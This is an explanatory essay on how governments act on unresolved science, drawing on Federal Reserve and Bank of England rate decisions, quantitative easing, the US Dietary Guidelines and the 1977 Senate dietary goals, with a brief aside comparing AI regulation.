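# Acting on unresolved science in dietary guidelines and central bank policy

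## What dietary agencies and central banks decide, and why their science stays disputed

Governments regularly make policy in fields where the experts disagree. Monetary policy and official dietary advice are two long-running cases. A central bank, the public institution that manages a country's money, sets an interest rate that influences how much people borrow and spend, and therefore how fast prices rise. Health and agriculture departments publish advice on what to eat, which also shapes the meals that public programmes serve. Central banks and these departments have to make decisions while economists still argue about how interest rates affect prices, and nutrition scientists about how particular foods affect health.

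### The policy rate and the inflation target

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets to influence spending and inflation. In the United States it is the federal funds rate, which banks pay to borrow from one another overnight. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, controls this rate indirectly, by paying interest on the balances that banks keep with it. Banks have little reason to lend at a lower rate than the Fed pays them, so when the Fed raises the interest it pays, the overnight rate rises too.

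Economists use the term "transmission" for the rest of the chain, from the overnight rate to output and prices. *Monetary Policy*, a Federal Reserve guide for the public, describes it roughly as follows. When the Fed raises its policy rate, rates on short-term loans and floating-rate mortgages rise almost at once. Rates on longer loans depend on where lenders expect the policy rate to go over the life of the loan, so a change in expectations can move mortgage rates before the Fed acts. Higher rates also put downward pressure on share and house prices and strengthen the dollar, which makes American goods harder to sell abroad. Households put off buying cars and houses, and firms drop projects that would have been profitable only at the old rate. Demand slows relative to what the economy can produce, unemployment tends to rise and inflation tends to fall. A rate cut has the opposite effects.

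The delay between a change in the rate and its effect is called the transmission lag. The San Francisco Fed's *How does monetary policy affect the U.S. economy?* estimates that the main effects take three months to two years for output and perhaps one to three years, or more, for inflation. A committee that raises its rate in December 2026 is therefore trying to influence inflation around 2028, which it can only forecast.

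An inflation target is the rate of price increase that a central bank publicly commits to. The Fed and the Bank of England both target 2% a year, a figure the government sets in Britain. The US Congress asked the Fed for "stable prices," "maximum employment" and moderate long-term interest rates without specifying an inflation rate, and the Fed has defined stable prices as 2% inflation since 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Fed faces no formal repercussions if it misses its goals. Its two main goals, stable prices and maximum employment, can conflict, as when inflation and unemployment are both high. The Fed says it will then take a "balanced approach" that weighs how far each goal is from being met and for how long, but it gives no formula for the weighing.

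Committees make these decisions by vote. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the Fed's policy rate, has twelve voting members: the seven governors in Washington, the president of the New York Fed and, in rotation, four of the other eleven regional presidents. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has nine members. Neither committee is always unanimous. In July 2026 the FOMC voted nine to three to keep its rate unchanged (Federal Reserve, 2026). The MPC had earlier voted six to three against a rise, but in November it voted eight to one for a rise, with the ninth member wanting a bigger one. *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that rise as the first in three years.

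### The Dietary Guidelines and whom they bind

The Dietary Guidelines for Americans are the US government's advice on what to eat. The agriculture and health departments first published them in 1980, and a 1990 law requires a new edition at least every five years. Under the U.S. Code, the advice must rest on "the preponderance of the scientific and medical knowledge" at the time. This modest standard requires the weight of the evidence to support the advice, but it doesn't require proof or agreement among scientists. Congress has in effect told the departments to publish on schedule whether or not the science is settled.

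Before each edition, a scientific panel called the Advisory Committee reviews the evidence. Barry's (2023) report for Congress, *The Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, describes its members as experts from outside the federal government. The committee only advises the two departments, which write the final text. For the 2025–2030 edition, published in January 2026, the departments set the committee's report aside and commissioned another review.

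Some of the advice in that edition is specific. The National Agricultural Law Center lists 1.2 to 1.6 grams of protein a day per kilogram of body weight (84 to 112 grams for someone who weighs 70 kilograms), three servings of vegetables, and no more than 10% of calories from saturated fat.

The Dietary Guidelines "do not carry the force of law" (*What's on the Menu?*, National Law Review, 2026), and most people ignore them. A 2022 report from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cited by the National Agricultural Law Center, found that 25.3% of adults had heard of MyPlate, the plate-shaped graphic that summed up earlier editions, and 8.3% had tried to follow it.

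The Guidelines are binding in a narrower sense, because other statutes require federal programmes to match their food to the latest edition. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Latest Update to Nutrition Standards for School Meals* covers the requirement that school meal standards be "consistent with the goals" of the most recent Guidelines. CSPI, a consumer group that campaigns on nutrition, lists similar provisions, including one for the meals that states use federal grants to provide for older people. The Nutrition Policy Institute, a research centre at the University of California, adds child care and the programme for pregnant women and infants, and says tens of millions of people eat under these rules each day.

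Even school meals follow the guidelines only loosely and after a delay. A new edition doesn't change menus until the agriculture department (USDA) turns it into regulations, and the department has considerable discretion over that. It wrote limits on added sugar into the school rules in 2024, four years into the 2020–2025 edition. It decided that the 2015–2020 edition was similar enough to the previous one to need no new rules. After the January 2026 release, K-12 Dive, a trade publication for school administrators, reported that schools were waiting for regulations while still working towards the previous administration's sugar and sodium limits. USDA proposed new rules on 2 December 2026. They would require protein at every meal, ban artificial sweeteners, and cost an extra $4 billion to $8 billion over five years, according to Skinner (2026), in *How school lunch could change as USDA announces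 new rule*.

### Why the disputes last

Economists cannot rerun the economy without the Fed's September 2026 rate rise to see what difference it made. They have to separate any effect of the rise, which would appear one to three years later, from everything else that moves inflation. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for that month, the staff attributed the year's higher inflation mostly to past tariff increases, energy and input costs pushed up by geopolitical conflict, and higher prices for technology goods amid the building of AI data centres.

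Simple correlations also mislead. Central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation often occur together, and a careless reader could conclude that high rates cause high inflation. Statisticians also keep revising the figures. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, noted in the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) that the estimate of growth for the first half of the year had risen from 1.8% to 2.4%. The Fed's staff put August inflation at 3.8% under the old method of calculation and 3.6% under a new one.

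Nutrition scientists can run experiments, which most macroeconomists cannot, but heart disease and cancer develop over decades, and people rarely keep to an assigned diet for that long. As they drift back to what they like, the two groups in a trial end up eating much the same food, so a finding of "no difference" may mean only that their diets differed too little. Researchers therefore run short trials and measure a stand-in such as blood cholesterol, or they follow large numbers of people who choose their own food. But people who eat a lot of vegetables also tend to smoke less and earn more, and researchers can never fully adjust for such differences. Removing one food also changes the rest of the diet. People who cut butter eat more of something else, and the result depends on what they eat instead.

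Sometimes scientists don't share a definition of what they are studying. Martin (2026) explained in *Real Food Focus Drives New School Meal Plan* that studies have defined ultraprocessed food differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The health department proposed a first federal definition on the same day as the school meal rule. ABC News reported in *Trump administration proposes new school lunch rules* (2026) that the definition is only for research so far, and that the department said it was not declaring such foods "harmful to human health".

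Only part of the science is in dispute. The Nutrition Policy Institute sharply criticised the new Guidelines but agreed with their advice on vegetables, sugary drinks and highly processed food. Its scientific objections were mainly to the higher protein goal and the prominence of meat and full-fat dairy. Central bankers likewise agree on most of the chain of effects from interest rates to prices, but disagree about how strong and fast particular links are.

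### Three kinds of doubt

"The science is uncertain" can mean at least three things, and they call for different responses.

Two officials can agree on a model of the economy and still vote differently because they disagree about a number in it. Most economists accept that there is a maximum level of employment the economy can sustain without rising inflation. Nobody can observe that level, which the FOMC calls "not directly measurable", and it shifts over time. In August 2026 US unemployment stood at 4.1%. If the lowest sustainable rate was 4.5%, the economy was overheating and the policy rate should probably have gone up. If it was 3.7%, employers could still have hired more people without setting off inflation.

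Rival models differ on whether a jump in energy prices spreads to other prices and wages. In July 2026 the MPC expected a weak economy to limit the spread, since firms short of customers cannot easily raise prices and workers who fear for their jobs do not press for higher pay. In that case, the jump raises inflation only temporarily, and a higher policy rate mostly reduces output. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November gives more weight to the possibility that firms and workers will react strongly, because energy prices are highly visible, inflation was already near levels at which people had reacted more strongly in the past, and firms and workers may have learned from five years of fast-rising prices to respond sooner. If they do, a committee that waits for wages to move before raising its policy rate will act too late.

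The Bank does not label these as competing models, and most MPC members probably believe some of each. But the disagreement is about how price-setting works, so a better estimate of one number would not resolve it. The evidence in November did not resolve it either. The Bank found few signs of knock-on effects so far, which both accounts allow for at an early stage. The MPC raised its rate to 4% anyway, partly because the economy had turned out stronger than it expected in July. It forecast that inflation would climb from 3.5% to a peak of about 5% by mid-2027. If British lags resemble American ones, the rate increase will have most of its effect after that peak.

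*Disagreement about values.* The Nutrition Policy Institute also objected that the new Guidelines promote meat and dairy without addressing the harm industrial animal farming does to people and the environment. Even people who agreed on exactly how beef affects the arteries could disagree about whether advice on healthy eating should take account of the climate, and no trial could settle that. In practice, this kind of disagreement is easy to mistake for a scientific one. The secretaries who rejected the Advisory Committee's report complained about both its focus on plant protein, which is at least partly a question of evidence, and its "health equity" framework, which is mostly a question of values.

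### Why waiting is also a decision

On 28 October 2026 the FOMC left its rate at 3.75% to 4%, saying "the accumulation of more information" would help it choose. The committee voted 10–2 to hold, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). Irwin (2026) reported in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* that both dissenters, the governor Lisa Cook and the Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack, wanted a quarter-point rise. Hammack belongs to a group on the committee that sees inflation spreading and becoming entrenched.

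A central bank can loosen or tighten policy even by leaving its interest rate unchanged, because the cost that matters to borrowers is the cost after inflation. Someone who borrows at 6% and expects prices to rise by 3% pays about 3% in real terms. If expected inflation rises to 4% and the central bank does nothing, the real cost falls to about 2%, which encourages borrowing when the bank would like less of it. When expected inflation falls, an unchanged rate tightens policy.

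Warsh had a case for patience because credit had tightened somewhat since the September rate rise, and the Fed could watch where energy prices went. But rate rises take a year or more to affect inflation, so the Fed could learn very little about the effect of that rise from a few more weeks of data. Inflation had also been above the target for close to six years by then.

School kitchens are even less able to wait for the science to be settled, since federal child nutrition programmes serve more than nine billion meals a year. If the agriculture department put off its new rule until scientists agreed about protein, cooks would keep following the 2024 rule, which rests on an earlier reading of the same disputed literature. Delay may be the better course, since a spokeswoman for the School Nutrition Association warned that protein is expensive to buy and store, and that manufacturers would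 have to reformulate what they sell to schools. But the department would still be choosing to base children's meals on the older reading.

Legislators who deal with artificial intelligence are in the same position. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers disagree about how hard it is, which methods work, and what evidence would show that a given system is safe. They disagree partly because they are unsure of numbers, such as how often a system misbehaves, partly because they have rival accounts of whether today's training methods will still work on more capable systems, and partly because they differ over how much risk the benefits are worth. Meanwhile, developers keep training and releasing systems. A legislature that waits for researchers to agree leaves those releases to existing law or, where none applies, to the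 developers' own judgement.

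## Issuing advice before scientists agreed: the 1977 US dietary goals

In January 1977, three years before the first Dietary Guidelines, the US Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs advised Americans to eat less fat, sugar and salt. Its report, *Dietary Goals for the United States* (1977), set a numerical target for each. George McGovern, who chaired the committee, said that changes in the American diet threatened public health as much as smoking did. The committee warned that its goals might be controversial because they rested mostly on associations between diet and disease, and it expected "honest professional disagreement" to continue.

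### How senators came to write dietary advice

The committee was set up in 1968 and spent its early years on hunger. In *Washington- Dietary Guidelines*, a memoir he wrote in the early 1990s, Mark Hegsted said that by the mid-1970s the food programmes the committee had championed were large and unlikely to grow, and the committee was losing momentum. In July 1976 Hegsted, a professor of nutrition at Harvard, testified at its hearings on diet and "killer diseases" that Americans should eat less meat, fat, cholesterol and sugar, and more fruit, vegetables and cereals. The goals published six months later were nearly the same as his list.

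Nick Mottern, a member of the committee's staff, drafted most of the report. Four outside advisers helped: Hegsted, the former assistant health secretary Philip Lee, the Berkeley nutritionist Sheldon Margen, and Beverly Winikoff of the Rockefeller Foundation. Hegsted strongly supported the goals but did not think it was "a very strong report", and he changed only what he thought wrong or unsupportable. He first thought of sending the draft to the Food and Nutrition Board, the panel of the National Academy of Sciences that traditionally advised the government on nutrition. The board never saw it, mainly because the Senate was about to dissolve the committee and the board could not have replied in time.

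The committee's evidence consisted of its hearings, the opinions of experts, and guidelines that official and professional bodies in the United States and at least eight other countries had already issued. Much of the underlying research compared populations. For instance, breast and colon cancer were uncommon in countries where people ate little animal fat, and became much more common among Japanese migrants who took up an American diet. The figures for what Americans ate were rough because they measured food that "disappeared" into the market, including fat that cooks later trimmed and threw away.

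In February 1977, Robert Levy, director of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, told the committee that people with high blood cholesterol had more heart attacks and that diet could lower cholesterol by 10% to 15%. He said it was "unproven" that lowering cholesterol prevented heart attacks, although he saw a great deal of circumstantial evidence that it did. No clinical trial had shown a difference in heart attacks or deaths. Levy thought earlier investigators had underestimated how hard such an effect would be to demonstrate.

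### The goals and their revision

The committee published a second edition in December 1977, after meat and egg producers had asked for and received hearings of their own.

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight | No goal | Eat only as many calories as you use |
| Carbohydrate | Raise to 55–60% of calories | Raise starches and natural sugars from 28% to 48% |
| Total fat | Cut from 40% to 30% of calories | Same |
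| Saturated fat | Cut to 10% of calories | Same |
| Cholesterol | Cut to 300 mg a day | Same |
| Sugar | Cut to 15% of calories | Cut refined and processed sugar to 10% |
| Salt | Cut to 3 g a day | Cut to 5 g a day |
| Meat | Eat less meat, more poultry and fish | Eat less animal fat; choose meat, poultry and fish that reduce saturated fat |

The most visible cut in the second edition of the Select Committee's *Dietary Goals for the United States* (1977) was the advice to eat less meat. The senators explained there that they had only meant to reduce fat and had never recommended less protein. Senator Robert Dole of Kansas welcomed the deletion. Hegsted still thought the original advice was correct but did not object, because he knew there was "very little direct evidence to support it". The producers' lobbying and the weak evidence both favoured the change, so it is hard to tell which decided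 it. The target for saturated fat did not change, but shoppers no longer had the plainest instruction for meeting it.

The committee decided that 3 grams of salt, or even 2, was probably right for people with high blood pressure, and that 5 was more appropriate for everyone else. It also told readers to treat each figure as the centre of a range. The range for salt was 4 to 6 grams, which excluded the committee's figure from the first edition.

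Charles Percy, the committee's senior Republican, wrote for himself and two other senators that science could not yet support a specific cholesterol limit for the general public. Canada's health department had dropped its own advice on cholesterol that October. Percy asked for a statement in bold print, beside the goals, that the value of dietary change was still controversial. The committee printed a weaker caveat there, that the recommendations "do not guarantee improved protection" from disease but do make it more probable.

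### Who had to prove what

Edward Ahrens, a professor of medicine at Rockefeller University, told the committee that advice to the public on preventing heart disease through diet was "premature, hence unwise". He preferred to have doctors identify high-risk patients and advise them individually. The American Medical Association wrote in April 1977 that the evidence of benefit was not conclusive and that the goals had a "potential for harmful effects". According to Hegsted, Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, privately predicted that the Food and Nutrition Board "would never support that kind of nonsense". These critics put the burden of proof on those who wanted people to change their diets, much as a drug company must show that a pill is safe and effective before selling it.

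Hegsted rejected this starting point. He said at the press conference in January that nobody had designed or tested the existing American diet. It had grown out of affluence, farm productivity and the food industry, and people who ate that way had high rates of heart disease, some cancers and diabetes. He therefore asked "not why should we change our diet but why not?" He argued that eating less fat, sugar and salt had no identifiable risks and could have important benefits. McGovern added that officials were obliged to acknowledge the link between diet and disease. The committee also quoted Marc Lalonde, the Canadian health minister, who had written that "action has to be taken even if all scientific evidence is not in".

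A little arithmetic shows where the two sides part. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is right, *B* the benefit if it is right, and *H* the harm if it is wrong. Issuing it is worthwhile, on average, when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If wrong advice does no harm, *H* is zero and almost any chance of being right is enough to justify it. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the advice should be more likely right than wrong. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, the government should be at least 90% sure. Hegsted's argument therefore works only if *H* is small. Ahrens's "hence" also needs a premise, such as that premature advice may do real harm, or that better evidence will come soon and the advice will be hard to take back. The medical association did supply such a premise when it warned of harmful effects.

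Hegsted estimated that a 5% fall in the average person's cholesterol would reduce coronary disease by 10% to 15%. Most individuals would gain very little, but the national gain would be large. Harms would add up in the same way, so a side effect too small for a doctor to notice in any one patient could outweigh the benefit if 220 million people were exposed to it.

Hegsted's claim that there were no identifiable risks was too confident. The committee looked into one risk, mineral deficiency, and concluded that the general public was safe. But within a year it had found groups for whom the original advice might be wrong. The second edition advised against low-fat dairy products for young children, and suggested relaxing the cholesterol limit for children, the elderly and women before menopause so that they could eat more eggs.

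A larger risk was what people would eat instead. *Dietary Goals* recommended whole grains, fruit and vegetables, but the government could not make people follow all of this advice. *The Origins of the Obesity Epidemic in the USA* reports that between national surveys in 1976–1980 and 1999–2000, fat fell from 36.7% to 32.3% of men's calories, and by a similar amount for women. But people ate more calories in total, so the amount of fat they ate seems to have risen slightly. By 2000 the Advisory Committee worried that people who followed the low-fat advice might eat too many calories as carbohydrate, according to a passage quoted in *Alternative Dietary Patterns for Americans*.

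That sequence shows a plausible way for *H* to be above zero, which a list of foods to eat less of would not reveal. It does not prove that the advice made anyone fat, because many other things changed over those two decades, and people who ignored the advice may have gained weight too. Hegsted was right that the existing diet should not be presumed safe, but he came close to presuming that his own proposal was.

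### The first Dietary Guidelines and the academy's reply

Hegsted moved to USDA as head of nutrition, and he and other officials had to decide what the government as a whole would say. They could not agree on a review of the evidence, so they voted to accept the conclusions of a panel from the American Society for Clinical Nutrition. This was risky for supporters of the goals because Ahrens chaired the panel.

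The panel scored each proposed link between diet and disease out of 100, with up to 20 points for each of five kinds of evidence, including comparisons of populations, trials and animal studies. In the May 1979 results that Hegsted reports, the average score was 58 for saturated fat and hardening of the arteries, 62 for cholesterol, 74 for salt and high blood pressure, and only 13 for carbohydrate and diabetes. The panellists disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points on cholesterol. Hegsted and his colleagues took an average above 50 as reasonable support, which was a fairly arbitrary standard of proof. The scores were not probabilities, and the right cut-off would depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

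The first Dietary Guidelines followed in 1980, as a 20-page pamphlet with seven pieces of advice. Americans should eat a variety of foods, keep to a desirable weight, get enough starch and fibre, drink alcohol only in moderation, and avoid too much fat, sugar and salt. The pamphlet left out the senators' numbers. Hegsted says the officials made the wording as general and non-quantitative as they could. This made the advice easier to defend, since "too much" of anything is bad by definition, but it didn't tell readers what amount was too much.

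In May 1980 the Food and Nutrition Board published *Toward Healthful Diets*, which found too little evidence to advise healthy adults in general to cut fat and cholesterol. It recommended eating a varied diet, keeping a sensible weight and using salt in moderation. For people who were overweight or needed few calories, it also recommended less fat. According to GAO's *National Academy of Sciences' Reports on Diet and Health* (1984), a review by Congress's auditors, the board thought Americans were generally healthy and long-lived, partly because of their diet, and wanted proof that any change was safe and effective before recommending it.

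The board did not apply this standard evenly. Critics pointed out that its evidence on salt was weaker than the evidence on fat that it had rejected. One author told GAO that the board advised moderation because people ate far more salt than they needed, to no purpose, which is essentially the same reasoning as Hegsted's "why not?"

Much of the public criticism concerned the authors. Several board members had research grants from food companies or consulted for them. The academy knew this when it appointed them, and answered that such money does not necessarily bias a scientist. The board's panel of consumer representatives resigned, citing the industry ties, the absence of epidemiologists on the board, and the recommendations. In September 1980 the academy tightened its rules to require a review of a standing board's membership before the board took on a study outside its original task.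 The ties were a reason to check the board's reading of the evidence, but could not show that it was wrong. Ahrens and others held the same position on scientific grounds.

Supporters of the goals had also tried to influence the choice of reviewers. USDA had planned to pay the board to examine *Dietary Goals* but withdrew the offer in February 1978. According to GAO, the department later attributed this to a reorganisation. But Hegsted recalled that he and his future deputy had agreed that the board "should not be allowed to evaluate" the goals, and that the deputy somehow got the request withdrawn. He also believed that Handler had filled the board with opponents. The board eventually paid for a much smaller study itself, which cost about $10,000.

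In 1982 another academy committee, with about $1 million from the National Cancer Institute, recommended cutting fat to 30% of calories to reduce the risk of cancer. Some of the research was new, but GAO concluded that a major reason for the difference was that the two groups disagreed about how much evidence public advice requires. Nobody had set a common standard, and policymakers, food companies and consumer groups were still debating how much evidence was enough when the academy's National Research Council returned to diet and chronic disease in 1989.

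### The 2015 audit

In *Evidence from randomised controlled trials did not support the introduction of dietary fat guidelines*, Harcombe, Baker and colleagues (2015) reviewed the trials that American and British officials could have consulted before issuing their advice in 1977 and 1983. They found six randomised trials of changes in dietary fat, with 2,467 participants, all men. Five enrolled only men who already had heart disease.

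In all, 740 of the men died, 370 in the diet groups and 370 in the control groups. Pooling the trials gave a risk ratio of 0.996 for death from any cause, where 1 would mean no difference. Heart disease killed 207 men in the diet groups and 216 in the control groups, a ratio of 0.989. Cholesterol fell by an average of 12.6% in the diet groups and 6.5% in the control groups. Five of the six trials tested neither the 30% target for total fat nor the 10% target for saturated fat. The sixth, in Sydney, tested a diet with 10% saturated fat, and 39 men died on it, compared with 28 in the control group.

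The audit confirms that the senators had no proof from trials. They had not claimed to have any, and the second edition printed Levy's testimony that the trials had shown no difference in deaths. But the pooled result is too imprecise to show that the diets had no effect. Its 95% confidence interval for heart deaths runs from 22% fewer to 25% more. By Hegsted's estimate, the extra fall in cholesterol should have prevented somewhat more than 10% to 15% of coronary disease. The interval includes a benefit of that size, but it also includes an equally large harm.

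One critic quoted in FoodNavigator's *Study claims fat guidelines 'should not have been introduced'* replied that the relevant question was whether all the evidence up to 2015 supported the guidelines. That is the right question for someone deciding what to eat, but later evidence cannot show whether officials were justified in 1977. Nutrition scientists still dispute how much saturated fat and sugar each contribute to heart disease. Another critic, Professor Williams, thought the study's findings were misguided but shared the concern that people had replaced saturated fat with sugar.

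Harcombe and colleagues think that larger and longer trials in healthy people of both sexes might have supported the guidelines, but that the opportunity to run them passed once drug treatment became the norm. If so, a government that waited for the proof Ahrens wanted would have waited indefinitely.

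## Buying bonds before the mechanism was understood: quantitative easing

The senators who issued the 1977 dietary goals had a plausible account of how their advice would work, but no trials to confirm it. The central bankers who turned to quantitative easing (QE) in 2008 and 2009 had weaker theoretical support, because some of the best-known models in economics implied that it would do almost nothing. In QE, a central bank buys large amounts of bonds with newly created reserves, which are the balances that commercial banks keep at the central bank. Central bankers tried it because they had little room left to cut short-term interest rates, their usual tool. By March 2009 the policy rate was 0.5% in Britain and between 0% and 0.25% in the United States, and cutting it far below zero would have given people a reason to hold cash instead.

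The Fed moved first, announcing on 25 November 2008 that it would buy up to $500 billion of mortgage-backed securities (bonds that pay out from home loans) and up to $100 billion of debt from the government-sponsored mortgage agencies. In March 2009 it raised the total to as much as $1.75 trillion, including $300 billion of US government bonds. The Bank of England's MPC began that month with £75 billion of purchases, almost all of them British government bonds (gilts), and had raised the total to £200 billion by November. Buying in instalments gave the MPC some protection against buying the wrong amount, but it had little time to see the effects of one instalment before deciding on the next.

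### What happens in a purchase

Suppose the Bank of England buys a gilt from a pension fund for £100. The fund has no account at the Bank, so the Bank credits £100 of new reserves to the fund's commercial bank, which adds £100 to the fund's deposit.

| | Change in what it owns | Change in what it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | −£100 gilt, +£100 deposit | None |
| Commercial bank | +£100 reserves | +£100 deposit, owed to the fund |
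| Central bank | +£100 gilt | +£100 reserves, owed to the commercial bank |

The fund has exchanged a bond for a deposit that pays very little, and nobody is richer at this point. QE is supposed to work through what the fund does next. If it uses the deposit to buy another gilt or a company's bond, it pushes up the price and lowers the yield, which is the return a buyer earns at that price. A bond that pays £4 a year for ever yields 4% at a price of £100, and 3% at £133. Companies and households can then borrow more cheaply.

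The central bank owns bonds that pay a fixed rate for years, but it pays the policy rate on the reserves it owes, and that rate can change at any meeting. This mismatch did no harm while the policy rate stayed near zero.

### Why theory predicted little effect

Neil Wallace had given the basic argument for why such purchases might not affect bond prices in *A Modigliani-Miller Theorem for Open-Market Operations* (1981). When a central bank buys a risky bond, households bear the same risk as before, but as taxpayers instead of investors. If the bond loses value, the central bank hands less money to the treasury, and taxpayers eventually make up the difference. Households that notice this will adjust their portfolios to offset the purchase, and the bond's price will not move. The argument assumes that investors care only about what an asset pays and when, that they can trade freely, and that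 the government doesn't change its tax and spending plans because of the purchase.

In *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy*, Eggertsson and Woodford (2003) reached a similar result for an economy whose policy rate is stuck at zero. In their model, bond purchases affect output and prices only if they change what people expect the central bank to do with its policy rate later.

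Economists had several theories under which QE would work, but they did not agree on which one was true. Ben Bernanke, who was the Fed's chairman when each of its first three rounds of purchases began, joked in January 2014 that the problem with QE was that "it works in practice, but it doesn't work in theory", which was an exaggeration.

One of these theories is about scarcity. A pension fund that owes pensions in thirty years wants thirty-year gilts and will not readily accept a substitute. If the central bank buys a large share of them, the fund has to compete for what is left. Yields should then fall most on the bonds the central bank buys and on close substitutes, and stay lower for as long as it holds them.

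Another theory is that purchases work as a signal. A central bank that owns many long-term bonds will lose money if it raises its policy rate, so buying them may convince investors that it intends to keep the rate low. In that case, investors should lower their forecasts of the policy rate, and yields should also fall on bonds that the central bank doesn't buy. A credible public statement about future rates, known as forward guidance, might have the same effect without any purchases.

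Purchases might also repair a broken market. In a panic, dealers who would normally buy cheap bonds cannot borrow the money to do so, and prices fall below what a patient investor would pay. A central bank can always pay, so it can buy when dealers cannot. If this explanation is right, purchases have large effects in a crisis and small ones in calm markets.

The theories differ most in practice when the central bank wants to sell. If purchases worked by making bonds scarce, selling pushes yields back up. If they worked by repairing the market, the central bank can sell after the panic and do little harm. If they worked as a signal, a sale matters only when investors take it as news about the policy rate.

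### What the event studies measured

Most of the early evidence came from event studies. Investors trade on news of a purchase before the central bank buys anything, so researchers measured how far yields moved in the day or two after each announcement and added up the changes.

In *The Financial Market Effects of the Federal Reserve's Large-Scale Asset Purchases*, Gagnon, Raskin and colleagues (2011) measured how yields changed around eight Fed announcements between November 2008 and November 2009. In total, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 0.91 percentage points and the ten-year agency debt yield by 1.56, while the two-year Treasury yield fell by only 0.34. They attributed most of the ten-year fall to a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for committing their money for a long time. That fits the scarcity theory better than the signalling theory. But economists have to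 estimate the term premium with a model because they can't observe it, so the evidence for scarcity over signalling is less direct than the evidence that yields fell.

Joyce, Lasaosa and colleagues (2011), in *The Financial Market Impact of Quantitative Easing in the United Kingdom*, used two-day windows around six announcements and found that gilt yields fell by about one percentage point. Market forecasts of the policy rate moved much less, so they too thought scarcity explained most of the fall.

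Krishnamurthy and Vissing-Jorgensen (2011) compared different kinds of bond in *The Effects of Quantitative Easing on Interest Rates*. In the Fed's first round, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 1.07 percentage points over five announcements, and yields on mortgage bonds and risky company bonds fell too. In the second round, in 2010 and 2011, the Fed bought only Treasury bonds, worth $600 billion. Yields on Treasury and agency bonds then fell by more than yields on mortgage and company bonds, which seemed to fall mainly because investors expected a lower policy rate. The results therefore gave some support to both scarcity and signalling. The difference between the rounds suggests that a central bank that wants cheaper mortgages may get little for its money if it buys government bonds.

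All of these studies depend on the announcement being the only important news in the window. On 17 September 2026, for example, the Bank of England announced both an unchanged policy rate and smaller bond sales. According to Lyon's *Borrowing costs fall after Bank 'surprises' markets with bond sale change* (2026), the ten-year gilt yield fell by 0.09 percentage points because traders expected both fewer rate rises and fewer gilts on the market. No event study could cleanly divide that fall between the two causes.

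A short window also cannot show whether an effect lasts. Greenlaw, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *A Skeptical View of the Impact of the Fed's Balance Sheet*, looked at a much wider set of days on which news about the Fed reached the bond market. They concluded that the Fed was not a dominant influence on ten-year yields in this period and that the initial effects of its announcements tended to fade. The raw change in the ten-year yield is some evidence for this view, since the yield rose from a little over 3.3% just before the first announcement to about 3.8% when the first round of purchases ended in March 2010.

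This pattern isn't decisive, because a successful programme could also produce it. If QE helped the economy recover, investors would have come to expect higher inflation and a higher policy rate, and yields would have risen. Telling success from failure requires knowing where yields would have gone without the purchases. The sceptics haven't shown that QE had no effect, but they have shown that the large effects estimated early on may not have lasted, which is a good reason not to scale those estimates by the size of later programmes.

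### Who did the measuring

Lower yields were meant to raise spending, but the evidence on output and inflation is weaker than the evidence on yields because researchers have to add a model of the economy to the event study. Joyce, Tong and Woods, who all worked at the Bank of England, estimated in a 2011 article in the Bank's *Quarterly Bulletin* that the first £200 billion of bond purchases had raised British output by 1.5% to 2% at the peak of their effect.

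In *Fifty Shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) compared 54 studies of QE in the United States, Britain and the euro area to see whether findings differed by researchers' affiliation. Papers by central bank researchers reported larger effects on output and inflation than papers by academics, and described them in more favourable language. Every central bank paper found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects also tended to have better careers afterwards.

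Central bank staff may find larger effects because they know the programmes better or choose more suitable methods, and the comparison cannot show which group is closer to the truth. But the career finding is hard to ignore, and the institutions that decided on QE employed many of the people who assessed it. Readers should probably discount the larger estimates somewhat, though not to zero, since half of the academic papers also found a significant effect.

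### Losses and who bears them

By 2021 the Bank of England had bought £875 billion of gilts, according to The Standard's *Bank of England slows pace of QT*. That July the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee published *Quantitative easing: a dangerous addiction?* The committee's members included Mervyn King, who had been governor when the Bank began QE. The committee found only limited evidence that QE had raised growth, and said that the Bank should explain its decisions more fully. It also warned that QE had made the public finances much more sensitive to a rise in the policy rate, and that no central bank had yet managed to reverse QE over the medium to long term.

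The Bank began raising its policy rate five months later. One of its auctions shows the effect on its portfolio. According to the Bank of England's *Operational Information for Participants* (2026), on 14 September 2026 it sold gilts that pay 0.875% a year and mature in October 2029 for an average of £88.55 per £100 of face value. If the Bank had bought them nine years before they matured, when the yield was 0.25%, it would have paid about £105.50 and lost about £17 on the price. By September 2026 it would also have been paying 3.75% interest on the reserves it had created to buy them, or nearly £4 a year, while receiving 87.5 pence a year in interest on the gilts.

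The British government bears such losses directly, because the Treasury has guaranteed the Bank against them since 2009. The Treasury received about £124 billion of profits up to 2022, when the payments reversed. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, estimated the net loss over the life of the programme at £164 billion. The Fed has no such guarantee. American taxpayers also bear its losses, but less visibly, because after a loss the Fed stops paying profits to the US Treasury until it has earned the money back. By the end of 2024 it had about $216 billion to recover.

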